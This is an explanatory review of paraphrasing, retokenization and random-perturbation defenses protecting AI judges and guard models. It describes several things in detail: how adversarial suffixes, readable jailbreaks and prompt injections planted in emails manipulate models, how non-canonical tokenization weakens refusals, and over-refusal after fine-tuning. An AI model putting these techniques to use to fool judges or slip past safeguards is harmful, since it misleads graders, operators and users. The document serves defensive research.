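# Paraphrasing, retokenization and random perturbation as defenses for AI judges and guard models

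## What these defenses do and where they sit in front of an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores, ranks or labels text written by a person or another model. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the process as E ← P(x ⊕ C), where x is the material being evaluated, C is the context around it (usually a template with the grading instructions), ⊕ joins the two, and the language model P generates the evaluation E. E can be a number on a scale such as 1 to 10, a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a choice among several options. Developers use AI judges to grade benchmark answers, to verify other models' output, and as reward models, whose scores steer another model's training.

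A guard model has the narrower job of labeling a prompt or an answer safe or unsafe before the surrounding system passes the text on. *TRACE* (2026) lists several current guard models, including Qwen3Guard, which Alibaba trained on 1.19 million labeled prompts and responses. Meta's Llama Guard 3 also outputs the category of harm it finds, according to *ExpGuard* (2026).

AI judges and guard models often evaluate text written by someone with a stake in the verdict. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker as an authorized submitter, such as someone whose exam answer a model will grade, a team entering its model in a benchmark, a contestant in a coding competition, or a user whose post faces moderation. The attacker controls only their own text. They cannot edit the judge's instructions or parameters, and in a comparison they cannot see the rival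 answer. Digital signatures and encryption don't prevent the attack, because the manipulated text comes from the person entitled to send it.

A preprocessing defense changes every input before the protected model receives it, whether or not the input looks suspicious. The change is meant to disrupt any manipulation while preserving the content. An operator could instead try to detect manipulated text and reject it, but *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of the field, reports that three detectors missed between 40% and 100% of the inputs produced by one attack on judges.

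### The path of one submitted answer

Suppose a student submits a mediocre 200-word answer to a physics question. It ends with a speed of 14.2 meters per second, followed by a line of unreadable characters that the student has reason to think will raise the grade.

The grading platform preprocesses only the student's answer and leaves the question and grading criteria unchanged. In a paraphrase defense, another language model rewords the answer. In retokenization, the platform keeps the same characters but splits them into different tokens for the judge. In random perturbation, a small program replaces or inserts characters at random positions. The platform then places the altered answer into the judge's template and records the judge's score as the verdict.

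None of these defenses requires retraining the judge. Paraphrasing and random character changes produce ordinary text, so they can be used even with a judge that the operator accesses through a text-only API. Retokenization requires control over how the judge's input is split into tokens, which such an API does not normally offer.

### Tokens, and why attack text might be fragile

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, and the language model receives a number for each token instead of the letters. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding (BPE), a compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted to splitting words.

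The method starts from single characters. It finds the most frequent pair of neighboring symbols in a body of text, merges that pair into a new symbol, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. In an example with the words "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider", the merges produce "lo", then "low", and also "er" at the end of a word. The word "lower" was not in the training text, but the tokenizer can apply these merges to split it into "low" and "er".

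The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so the same text always yields the same tokens. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this the canonical tokenization in *Broken Tokens?*. But the vocabulary still contains the smaller pieces, so "cat" could also be split into "c" and "at", or into single letters, and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Retokenization gives the model one of these other splits. The usual method, BPE-dropout, produces one by skipping some of the merges at random.

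All of these defenses start from the premise that much attack text comes from automated search, in which a program tries very many strings and keeps whatever moves the model's output in the desired direction. The search typically produces an adversarial suffix, an often unreadable string that the attacker appends to an input. The string has no meaning that could survive a change of form. When Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested paraphrasing and retokenization on chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, they hypothesized that attack strings exploit particular combinations of tokens, so breaking up the tokens might stop the attack. They also expected a paraphraser to preserve an ordinary instruction but fail to reproduce the attack string.

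Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested this fragility directly in *SmoothLLM*. They took suffixes that an automated search had found against two chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2, and randomly changed a small share of the characters in each suffix. The attacks succeeded less than half as often at nearly every share tested, and some kinds of change brought the success rate below 1% when applied to a tenth of the characters.

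These defenses also assume that honest text keeps its meaning when its form changes. This is roughly true, though the loss depends a good deal on the model and on how finely the text is split. Zheng and colleagues tested three chat-trained models on 20 benchmarks with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. With the text split into single characters, the figures were 90.8%, 79.4% and 62.0%. In a later multilingual test, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026), Qwen3-8B was the most robust model, but it still lost 11.39% on average under random splits and 16.09% under single-character splits.

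These defenses rely on the fragility of strings found by search, which leaves a gap that matters more for judges than for chat models. A submitter can also use readable language to persuade the judge that a poor answer deserves full marks, and a faithful paraphrase will keep that message. Li and colleagues ran 15 attacks against AI judges, and the one that came first with all four judges in their main comparison used fixed templates and no search. The fragility of searched-for strings gives no reason to expect protection from such an attack. If a defense does stop one, it must work some other way, possibly by making the whole submission harder to read.

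### One altered copy, or several and a vote

Preprocessing defenses come in two designs. One alters the prompt, for example by paraphrasing or retokenizing it, and the other combines a model's outputs on several altered prompts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, calls the first "input modification" and lists the second separately.

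Input modification replaces the original with one altered copy, and the judge gives a single verdict based only on that copy. Paraphrasing adds only one call to a language model, and retokenization adds little beyond a longer sequence of tokens. However, the judge can't check the copy against the original, so if the paraphraser drops a step from a student's derivation, the student loses the marks for it.

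The alternative is smoothing, in which the platform makes several independently altered copies of the input, runs the judge on each, and combines the results, usually by a vote. Robey and colleagues use several copies because a single random alteration may miss the part of the string that makes the attack succeed, whereas most alterations in a larger batch will change it. However, ten copies require ten runs of the judge, and Vassilev and colleagues add that output quality may also suffer.

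Voting cancels only errors that differ from copy to copy. If random character changes make one in ten copies of an essay unreadable, the other nine outvote it. But if the submission is a computer program, the changes may put a fatal typo in nearly every copy, and the majority verdict will then be wrong.

### Why a judge is harder to protect than a chat model

The early experiments with these defenses protected chat models, which can tolerate reworded input because they need only the gist of a request. Someone who asks how to bake banana bread will be content with an answer to "explain how to make bread using bananas". When the input is an attack, the defense succeeds even if the model refuses, misunderstands, or asks what the user meant, since none of those replies contains the harmful material.

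A judge has much less room for error. If it is grading a translation, the paraphraser may turn a clumsy rendering into fluent prose, and the judge then grades the paraphraser's English. In code, a single altered character can break a correct program. In the physics answer, a random change could turn 14.2 into 17.2. The judge also has to give an attacked submission the right grade, which is the one the mediocre answer would have received without the added line. If the altered text leads the judge to give it 1 out of 10, the defense has stopped the attack but the grade is still wrong.

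Test designers often want a judge's scores not to depend on wording. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a suite of stress tests, checks that a judge gives a paraphrase the same score as the original and changes its decision when an edit changes the correct label. Scoring paraphrases equally is sensible for factual correctness but a poor fit for tasks that assess the wording itself, such as judging translation or style, because the paraphrase is then a different answer and may deserve a different score.

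Retokenization preserves every character, which makes it look like the safest option for a judge, but it can change how well a model handles code and numbers, which judges often grade. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to pick the right description of a piece of code, and its accuracy rose from 68.6% to 82.9% when they fed it the text character by character. On sums and differences of ten-digit numbers, accuracy rose from 36.5% to 70.2% when they grouped the digits in threes from the right, rather than from the left as the tokenizer does. A judge's verdict on code or figures can therefore depend on how the text is split, regardless of the answer's merit.

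In the same experiments, all three models kept less of their performance on multiple-choice questions, where they had to output the choice directly, than on questions they could answer freely (for OLMo-2, 71.2% against 75.4%). A judge that returns only a score is closer to the multiple-choice case, so it might also lose more performance, but the study did not test judges.

Guard models fall somewhere in between. They classify what a text is about and seldom need its exact wording, but even without a defense they can flag harmless text or miss harmful text. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard, an open guard model, correctly classified only 77.03% of the harmless prompts it was tested on that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. With a model this sensitive to surface cues, a rewording that adds or drops one violent verb could change the label.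 A paraphraser might also tone down a dangerous request enough that the guard lets it through.

### Measuring an attack

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended result. For n attacked inputs,

ASR = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n,

where sᵢ is 1 if attack i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Everything hangs on what counts as success, and each study decides that for itself. Robey and colleagues, working with chat models, count a success when the response contains the objectionable material.

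Li and colleagues define attack success differently for judges that score a single answer and judges that compare two. When the judge scores a single answer, an attack succeeds if the score rises by more than any real change in the answer's quality would explain. A rise from 3 to 4 out of 10 can therefore count, even if the answer still fails. When the judge compares two answers, the success rate is how often it does not prefer the good reference answer, over both orders of presentation. This rate will be above zero even without an attack if the judge sometimes prefers the worse answer. A 40% success rate therefore means something quite different under each definition.

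The rate also depends on what the attacker knew. A static attack is prepared without regard to the defense it faces, while an adaptive attack is prepared with knowledge of the defense, for instance by a student who has read that the platform paraphrases every answer. Attackers also differ in how much of the system they can inspect. With white-box access they know all of it, including the parameters of the model and any paraphraser. With gray-box access they know part of it, and with black-box access they see only its outputs. The student who knows about the paraphrasing but cannot examine the paraphraser is an adaptive attacker with gray-box access.

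Researchers disagree about which attackers a defense should withstand. Jain and colleagues treat gray-box robustness as the practical target for language models and white-box robustness as an aspiration, because companies keep their models' parameters secret. Vassilev and colleagues want defenses tested against strong adaptive attacks, because the field has a record of defenses that looked good against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones. These positions are partly compatible, since a test can limit the attacker's access and still let them know that the defense exists, which a static test does not do.

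### Counting the honest inputs

Benign utility is how well the defended model still does its job on honest inputs. For defenses that alter the input, Li and colleagues measure it by how closely the judge's scores on clean answers match the scores it gave before the defense was added. Bad defenses can look excellent if benign utility is left out. Robey and colleagues give the trivial example of a chat model that never outputs anything, so no attack can make it give a harmful answer. Similarly, no attack can raise the scores of a judge that gives every submission the lowest score.

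Less absurd cases can also go wrong. In an invented example, a platform grades 1,000 submissions, of which 20 carry an attack and 980 are honest. Without a defense, 80% of the attacks succeed and the judge misgrades 5% of the honest work, so 16 attacks succeed and 49 honest submissions get the wrong grade. A preprocessing defense then cuts the attack success rate to 5%, which would look good in a paper's abstract, but raises the error rate on honest work to 15%. Now 1 attack succeeds, 15 fewer than before, and 147 honest submissions get the wrong grade, 98 more than before.

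Whether this defense is worth using depends on the share of submissions that carry an attack and on how harmful a successful attack is compared with an honest error. If the two are equally harmful and a is the attacked share, the defense reduces total harm only when 0.75a is greater than 0.10(1 − a), which means attacks must make up more than about 12% of submissions. If attacks make up only 2%, a successful attack would have to be more than about six and a half times as harmful as an honest error for the defense to help. That might well be true for a guard model that screens really dangerous material, but probably not for an exam grader.

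The operator's policy also affects how many harmless inputs are wrongly blocked because of the defense. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard as having a strict mode that treats controversial text as unsafe and a loose mode that treats it as safe. If paraphrasing a harmless but touchy question makes the guard label it controversial, strict mode blocks the question and loose mode lets it through.

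## Paraphrasing the input with another language model: the 2023 baseline test

Jain and colleagues published their test of paraphrasing as a defense in September 2023. They used GPT-3.5-turbo, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, to paraphrase the inputs to three small open chat models: Vicuna-7B, Guanaco-7B and Alpaca-7B. All four models are now long out of date, and the experiment did not test the defense on AI judges or guard models, but it clearly shows what a paraphrase can and cannot undo.

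The attack added a 20-token adversarial suffix to harmful requests that a safety-trained chat model would normally refuse. An automated search had refined the suffixes over 500 steps against Vicuna and Guanaco together. The search did not use Alpaca, so Alpaca's results show how well the suffixes transferred to another model. This was a static attack because the researchers ran the search without the paraphraser.

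The defense sent the whole prompt, both request and suffix, to GPT-3.5-turbo with the instruction "paraphrase the following sentences:" and passed only the paraphrase to the chat model. It capped the paraphrase at 100 tokens and set the temperature to 0.7. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, so at 0.7 the same prompt can produce different paraphrases.

An attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of 29 phrases typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This test is crude because a rambling, useless reply counts as a success if it contains none of the phrases, and mentioning that the act is illegal can make a harmful reply count as a failure.

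| Model | No suffix | Suffix, no defense | Suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.05 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.31 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Alpaca-7B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

Paraphrasing lowered the attack success rate on Vicuna to its level without a suffix, and came very close to doing so on Guanaco. It didn't turn any failed attack on Vicuna into a successful one. In one example, the paraphraser, GPT-3.5-turbo, dropped the suffix from a request for a plan to hack into a network and reworded it as a request for a strategy to "illegally obtain confidential data". The chat model refused. The paraphraser had added the word "illegally", which may have made the refusal more likely.

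### Why Alpaca hardly gained

Paraphrasing removes the suffix, and the model then responds as it would have without one. Alpaca complied with 95% of the harmful requests even when they had no suffix. The researchers had made their copy of Alpaca by training Meta's LLaMA model to follow instructions, nearly all of them harmless, so it had not learned to refuse harmful requests, and rewording them couldn't change that.

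This is easier to see if we ask what share of the attack's effect the paraphrase removed. If A is the success rate with the suffix, P the rate after paraphrasing and N the rate with no suffix, the share is

(A − P) / (A − N).

For Vicuna this is 0.74 / 0.74, or 100%, and for Guanaco it is 0.63 / 0.65, or 97%. For Alpaca it is 0.08 / 0.01, which is meaningless because the suffix had added only one percentage point. Alpaca's rate fell to 0.88, below its rate with no attack, because GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes refused to reword a harmful request and returned an apology, which Alpaca then answered.

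Similarly, even a perfect paraphrase can only restore the score a judge would have given without any manipulation. If that score is 8 out of 10 for a mediocre physics answer, the judge will still give 8 after the paraphrase removes the line of unreadable characters.

### What it cost on ordinary requests

To test how paraphrasing affects replies to harmless requests, Jain and colleagues paraphrased the instructions in AlpacaEval, a set of general user requests. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare each reply with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and reports how often the tested model's reply wins. Paraphrasing lowered performance by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and by 15% for Guanaco.

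Part of the loss may have occurred because GPT-3.5-turbo occasionally answered the request instead of rewording it. Vicuna then received the answer as its prompt and thanked the user for the information. The researchers also suspected that the loss would be larger for prompts with worked examples, which are common in longer, more technical requests.

The 100-token cap would matter much more for a judge than it did in this test. Most chatbot requests are short, but a 200-word physics answer is roughly 260 tokens. A paraphrase of similar length would be cut off less than halfway through, and the judge would not receive the final speed. A grading platform would have to raise the cap, which would also leave more room for the attacker's text.

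### Stronger paraphrasers and readable attacks

By 2025 researchers were testing paraphrasing with newer models and against attacks written in ordinary language. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested it against instructions planted in an email or calendar event. When a user asks Gemini to summarize the item, the planted text is meant to make Gemini send the user's passport number to the attacker. This is closer to judging than the 2023 test, because the attack is inside material that the model has to process.

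They used three static, automated attacks. Beam Search produces strings of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable instructions. The table gives the highest success rate of any attack text of each kind, before and after paraphrasing.

| Model and task | Beam Search | Actor Critic | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, email | 84.4% → 0% | 97.6% → 1% | 82.4% → 40% |
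| Gemini 1.5 Pro, email | 99.4% → 0.8% | 98.2% → 0% | 87.8% → 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, calendar | 98.6% → 17.6% | 96.8% → 53.0% | 100% → 77.4% |

On Gemini 1.5, paraphrasing nearly eliminated the random-looking strings and, more surprisingly, one of the two readable attacks, so readable attacks can depend on exact wording too. TAP, the other readable attack, still succeeded more than a third of the time, and more than three quarters of the time on Gemini 2.0. The newer model faced a different task, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the model. Still, a result from one generation shouldn't be assumed to hold for the next, as Shi and colleagues also stress.

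Attacks on chat models show a similar pattern. *Harmful Prompt Laundering* (2025) reports that paraphrasing with GPT-4o reduced the success rate of a jailbreak in ordinary language only from 70.76% to 48.65% on Claude 3.5 and from 72.88% to 44.42% on Llama 3. A faithful paraphrase keeps the message of a readable attack, so a better paraphraser may protect less against such attacks.

Shi and colleagues found that paraphrasing did not lower the quality of summaries of harmless emails. Across 10,000 summaries, the average quality score on Gemini 1.5 Flash rose slightly, from 0.287 to 0.305. They caution that paraphrasing could do more harm to prompts with many details, and that their data might not capture this. Grading depends on such details far more than summarizing a spam email does.

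A drop in failed tasks can also mask a rise in wrong results. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), an agent built on Llama failed 45 tasks with no defense and 23 with paraphrasing. Its refusals fell from 39 to zero, but its wrong results rose from 6 to 22. A Gemini agent's wrong results rose from 19 to 28, while a Haiku agent's fell from 10 to 5. The rise on Llama doesn't prove that paraphrasing damaged the text, because the agent was now attempting tasks it had previously refused. Still, an operator who would notice a judge's refusal to grade may never notice a wrong grade.

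### When the paraphraser returns something else

In the 2023 test, it helped when the paraphraser refused an input. Jain and colleagues describe this as a possible second benefit, since the attack must also get past the paraphraser's own safety training. They did get an attack string through a paraphraser when they had full knowledge of it. Shi and colleagues agree that a refusal works as an extra filter, but warn of problems when the paraphraser is stricter than the model it protects.

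If a toxicology student writes a good answer about lethal doses and the paraphraser refuses to rewrite it, the judge receives only "I cannot help with that" and gives it zero. A guard model could fail in the opposite direction by labeling the harmless refusal safe. If the system then passes on the original prompt, the dangerous request gets through. The operator therefore has to detect refusals and handle them separately, for instance by sending the original text to a person.

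Newer paraphrasers can also fail for no obvious reason. In *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), researchers gave GPT-4o a paraphrasing prompt recommended in earlier work, and it consistently replied with a stock sentence about its training cutoff date. It produced paraphrases only after they rewrote the prompt. Such a consistent failure is easy to spot in testing, but small changes in meaning are harder to notice. In *Say It Another Way* (2025), human annotators found that a GPT model had changed "the family with young kids" to "the family alongside young kids", which makes it sound as if the children belong to another family.

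### Paraphrasing only what a detector flags

Because paraphrasing lowers response quality on honest inputs, Jain and colleagues recommend pairing the paraphraser with a detector and rewording only the prompts it flags. A false alarm then makes the response somewhat worse, whereas a plain filter would have blocked the request.

Their detector measured perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text improbable. For a text of n tokens,

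log perplexity = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability that the model gives each token after the ones before it. Unreadable suffixes score very high. The researchers set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the harmful requests without suffixes, and at most 1% of the attacked prompts got under it on any of the five models they tried.

The detector also flagged 6.3% of ordinary AlpacaEval prompts on average, or 8.9% when it checked the text in short windows. Blocking that many ordinary requests would be unacceptable, but paraphrasing them does much less harm. If paraphrasing lowers performance by 10% and the system applies it to 9% of ordinary prompts, the overall loss is about 0.9%. This estimate assumes that paraphrasing lowers performance on flagged prompts only by the average amount. The real loss would be higher if code and formulas, which may look improbable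 to a detector, are also easily damaged by paraphrasing.

The larger weakness is that attacks the detector misses are not paraphrased. Shi and colleagues set a perplexity filter to flag 1% of honest emails on Gemini 1.5. It caught 75% of the Beam Search attacks on Flash and 68.75% on Pro, but none of the Actor Critic or TAP attacks. Paraphrasing every email had stopped nearly all the Actor Critic attacks, but that protection would be lost if only the emails flagged by this filter were paraphrased.

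Selective paraphrasing saves time and preserves quality. The protected model can't start until the paraphrase is ready, so every paraphrased input is delayed, whereas many filters can run alongside the model. A smaller paraphraser would be faster, but Shi and colleagues expect it to lose more detail. On a grading platform, selective paraphrasing could also be unfair, because two students could make the same mistake and only the one with unusual notation would have their answer reworded.

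### A mistake that disappears before grading

There is little direct evidence on whether paraphrasing protects AI judges. Li and colleagues tested eight defenses for these judges (three detection methods and five prevention methods), but none of them paraphrased the input.

Suppose the physics question asks how fast a ball lands after falling from rest off a 20.6-meter tower. The student correctly sets the energy lost in the fall, mgh, equal to the ball's kinetic energy, but writes kinetic energy as mv² instead of ½mv². The remaining steps follow from that error and give v = √(gh) = √(9.8 × 20.6) = 14.2 meters per second. The correct result is √(2gh), or 20.1 meters per second.

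The grading criteria give 3 points for using conservation of energy, 3 for the right energy formulas, 2 for the algebra and 2 for the final value. The student has earned 5 out of 10.

The paraphraser rewords the answer and writes the familiar ½mv². If it changes nothing else, the judge awards 3 points for the formulas but takes away the 2 for algebra, because v = √(gh) no longer follows from the line above. The score becomes 6, and the judge criticizes an algebra mistake that the student never made. If the paraphraser carries the correction through to 20.1, the score becomes 10. In both cases the judge correctly grades the paraphrase, but the score is wrong for the answer the student wrote.

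An attack success rate might not reveal this error. If the tester compares the paraphrased answer's scores with and without the adversarial suffix, both are 10, and the defense appears to have worked perfectly. The tester can see the error only by comparing those scores with a grade for the original text. The error also favors weak students, since the paraphraser has nothing to correct in a flawless answer.

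*Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a very similar problem in real grading at the University of California, Irvine, where GPT-4.1-mini transcribed calculus answers before a language model graded them. The transcriber occasionally corrected students' mathematical mistakes. Explicitly telling it not to helped, but corrections remained in under 2% of the samples. At close to that rate, a platform with 1,000 submissions would have nearly 20 answers changed, about as many as carried an attack in the earlier grading-platform example. When an answer box was blank or nearly blank, the transcriber sometimes wrote a full solution, until the researchers changed the prompt and the answer sheet.

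Transcribing messy handwriting involves more guesswork than rewording typed text, so these rates may not carry over to paraphrasing. Guessing also helped some students. In one answer, GPT-4.1-mini supplied missing parentheses that the student had clearly intended, and the grader gave the correct score, while a more literal transcription tool introduced typos that lost the student a point. A paraphraser would also have to judge whether a change repairs the notation or corrects a mistake, and a grader would often judge this differently.

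Other evidence suggests that models can usually reproduce false statements without correcting them. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models structured facts, some deliberately false, to write out as sentences. On a five-point scale of faithfulness to the input, sentences based on false facts scored only 0.05 lower than those based on true ones. This task wasn't paraphrasing either, but the result makes it seem unlikely that paraphrasing models would correct false statements wholesale.

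The exceptions involved facts that are easy to recognize. Given a false date of 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout changed it to 1620, the true year, despite an instruction to preserve every value. A grading platform could catch a change like that, or 14.2 becoming 20.1, by comparing the numbers before and after paraphrasing, but this check would miss corrections to words, such as "rises" becoming "falls".

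## Breaking words into smaller tokens: BPE-dropout

Retokenization leaves every character in place, so it can't correct a student's formula. The usual method is BPE-dropout, which Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita (2019) introduced in *BPE-Dropout* as a way to train translation models. They illustrate it with the word "unrelated".

### One word, with and without a skipped merge

A standard tokenizer starts with the nine letters of "unrelated". In each round it applies whichever possible merge ranks highest in its table.

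| Round | Merge | Tokens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | r + e | u, n, re, l, a, t, e, d |
| 2 | a + t | u, n, re, l, at, e, d |
| 3 | e + d | u, n, re, l, at, ed |
| 4 | u + n | un, re, l, at, ed |
| 5 | at + ed | un, re, l, ated |
| 6 | re + l | un, rel, ated |
| 7 | rel + ated | un, related |
| 8 | un + related | unrelated |

BPE-dropout adds a step to each round. Before choosing a merge, the tokenizer drops each possible merge with probability p, independently of the others. It then applies the highest-ranking merge that remains. If the same pair occurs twice in a word, as "er" does in "merger", each occurrence is dropped or kept separately. The tokenizer stops when no merges remain after the drop step.

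Suppose the first six rounds go normally, leaving "un", "rel" and "ated". The only merge now possible joins "rel" to "ated". If the tokenizer drops it, the word stays split into three tokens.

The tokenizer chooses which merges to drop anew in every round, so a merge dropped in one round can be applied in the next. p is therefore the probability of dropping a possible merge in a given round, although descriptions of the defense often present it as the share of merges that go missing. If k merges are possible, the chance that the tokenizer drops them all and stops is pᵏ. At p = 0.4, with the eight merges possible at the start of "unrelated", that chance is 0.4⁸, or less than one in a thousand. With one merge possible, it is 0.4, so a word that has reached "un", "rel", "ated" stays there 40% of the time, ends as "un" and "related" 24% of the time, and becomes a single token 36% of the time.

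By the time a dropped merge becomes available again, its letters may also have already merged with others. In one example from Provilkov and colleagues, "unrelated" ends up as "u", "n", "relate" and "d", although "relate" never appears in the standard merge sequence.

At p = 0 the tokenizer behaves normally, and at p = 1 it drops every merge and leaves single characters. A word of c characters has c − m tokens after m merges, so each merge that doesn't happen adds one token to the input. At p = 0.1, sentences in languages such as English and French had about 1.25 times as many tokens on average. Chinese and Japanese needed p = 0.6 for the same increase, so a platform that uses one value of p for every language will disturb some languages much more than others.

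### A training method used in reverse

Standard tokenization splits each word in only one way, which gives a translation model little chance to learn what the parts of a word mean. Provilkov and colleagues usually set p to 0.1 during training to vary the splits, and to 0 during translation. This raised translation quality by up to 2.3 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The models also handled misspelled text better, although their training included no artificial misspellings.

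The defense does the opposite. The protected model is trained on standard tokens and receives random splits only during use. Provilkov and colleagues found that a mismatch between training and use can severely harm performance. Models they trained at high values of p could not translate normally tokenized text at all.

Current chat models cope far better with a mismatch, and Zheng and colleagues traced this ability to training on example instructions and responses. Before this training, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-2 answered character-by-character text with near-gibberish full of doubled letters, but afterwards they answered fluently. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models process unusual splits as misspellings both before and after this training. In their account, a model without the training continues in the same misspelled style, while a model with it has learned to give a normal answer whatever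 the request looks like.

### The 2023 test at p = 0.4

Jain and colleagues tested retokenization as a milder alternative to paraphrasing. They reused the suffixes they had prepared against Vicuna and Guanaco, and added Falcon-7B-Instruct because its tokenizer has a different vocabulary. They tried dropout rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and averaged four runs, since the splits are random. The best rate for Vicuna and Guanaco was 0.4. The table gives attack success rates under the same refusal-phrase test as before.

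| Model | Suffix, normal tokens | Suffix, p = 0.4 | No suffix, normal tokens | No suffix, p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| Guanaco-7B | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

With retokenization, the attack still worked about half the time on both Vicuna and Guanaco. The defense removed 37% of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and 67% on Guanaco, compared with 100% and 97% for paraphrasing. The retokenization figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the dropout rate after seeing how each rate performed on the same attacks. Paraphrasing probably did better because the paraphraser usually left the suffix out, whereas retokenization keeps every character of it in the prompt.

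The attack success rate on Falcon rose from 0.70 to 0.78, possibly because breaking up the suffix returned the model to its usual behavior. Falcon complied more often without the suffix than with it, probably because the search that produced the suffix had not used Falcon. Jain and colleagues describe Falcon's rate as unchanged.

On ordinary requests, the AlpacaEval win rate fell from 54.41 to 47.64 for Vicuna and from 53.23 to 48.94 for Guanaco, relative losses of about 12% and 8%. Paraphrasing lowered win rates by roughly as much but gave a good deal more protection.

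In one of the paper's examples, Vicuna's response changed as the splits got finer. With normal tokens, it answered a request about counterfeit money that contained an attack. At p = 0.4 it refused, and at p = 0.8 it apologized, said it wasn't sure what the user was asking, and requested more context. Both the refusal and the request for context are fine from a chat model, but a judge that confused would have no sound basis for a grade.

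### Why unusual tokens weaken refusals

The defense raised Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests that had no suffix from 6% under normal tokenization to 11% at p = 0.4. Jain and colleagues read the outputs and found them coherent, so the rise did not come from counting gibberish as compliance because it lacked a refusal phrase. They concluded that safety training had taught the models to refuse properly tokenized requests, and that this behavior generalized poorly to disrupted ones.

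Li, Wu and Liu (2026) provide much more evidence for this explanation in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. They made small changes to spacing or spelling that split words into unfamiliar tokens, and measured whether five open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters were more likely to open their replies with a refusal or with agreement. When they selected changes to make agreement more likely, they succeeded on 80% to 100% of the harmful requests that each model had been more likely to refuse. Of 167 replies that followed such a reversal, 48% contained harmful material. In the rest, the model started to agree but produced nothing harmful.

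The lean toward refusal comes mostly from safety training. Three of the models had published versions from before that training, which leaned only weakly toward refusal, and the finished versions leaned 3.5 to 9 times as strongly. Li, Wu and Liu then searched 30,000 examples from three public safety-training datasets for deliberately broken-up text and found none. In tests, their scanner caught nearly all heavily altered prompts but missed many lightly altered ones, and the companies' own training data may differ from the public sets. Still, training that shows refusals only of clean text does little to teach a model to refuse broken-up text.

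However, the models could often understand the fragments. When shown 20 broken-up words of the kind that signal a dangerous request, they recovered 30% to 60%, depending on the model. A model may therefore understand a request well enough to answer it without recognizing it as one to refuse.

In these experiments, the researchers changed the text itself and chose the changes for their effect. BPE-dropout leaves the text unchanged and splits it at random, so it should weaken refusals much less than the 80% to 100% figure suggests. However, *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* cites earlier English-language experiments by Geh and colleagues (2025) in which carefully selected splits of an unchanged text got past safety training. Someone who submits ordinary text to a platform cannot normally choose how the platform tokenizes it. If the operator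 adds BPE-dropout, an attacker's text will be split in unusual ways, although only at random.

### Training the model on broken-up text

Jain and colleagues suggested applying BPE-dropout during fine-tuning, so that the model would also learn to refuse retokenized requests. This would be closer to how Provilkov and colleagues used the method. The idea works for ordinary tasks, because the multilingual study found that fine-tuning on varied splits of English text also reduced the losses in other languages.

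Refusals have proved harder to repair. Li, Wu and Liu trained models on altered harmful requests paired with refusals. On Gemma-3-4B, this cut the success rate of an attack that could try up to 200 altered versions of each request from 14.0% to 1.5%, but it also raised the share of harmless requests the model refused from 6.0% to 66.8%. Training on a preferred and a rejected answer to each request avoided this over-refusal but gave no reliable protection. Both kinds of training used the same lightweight fine-tuning method, so heavier training might do better.

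### Retokenization beside five other defenses

Jain and colleagues tested retokenization against one kind of attack. In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested it against six and compared it with five other existing defenses: a perplexity filter, paraphrasing with GPT-3.5, having the model check its own output for harm, reminding it to behave responsibly, and including an example of a refusal in its prompt. They made the comparison to introduce their own defense, SafeDecoding, which steers the first few tokens of a reply toward refusal. They ran retokenization at p = 0.2, half the rate that had worked best in 2023, so the defense may not have been at full strength.

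The table gives the share of replies that contained no refusal phrase. GCG adds a suffix found by search, and the other five attacks use mostly readable text. AdvBench and HEx-PHI are sets of harmful requests with no attack added.

| Input | Vicuna: none | Vicuna: paraphrase | Vicuna: retokenize | Llama 2: none | Llama 2: paraphrase | Llama 2: retokenize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 20% | 42% | 32% | 4% | 2% |
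| AutoDAN | 88% | 70% | 76% | 2% | 0% | 10% |
| PAIR | 88% | 26% | 76% | 18% | 12% | 20% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% | 8% | 40% |
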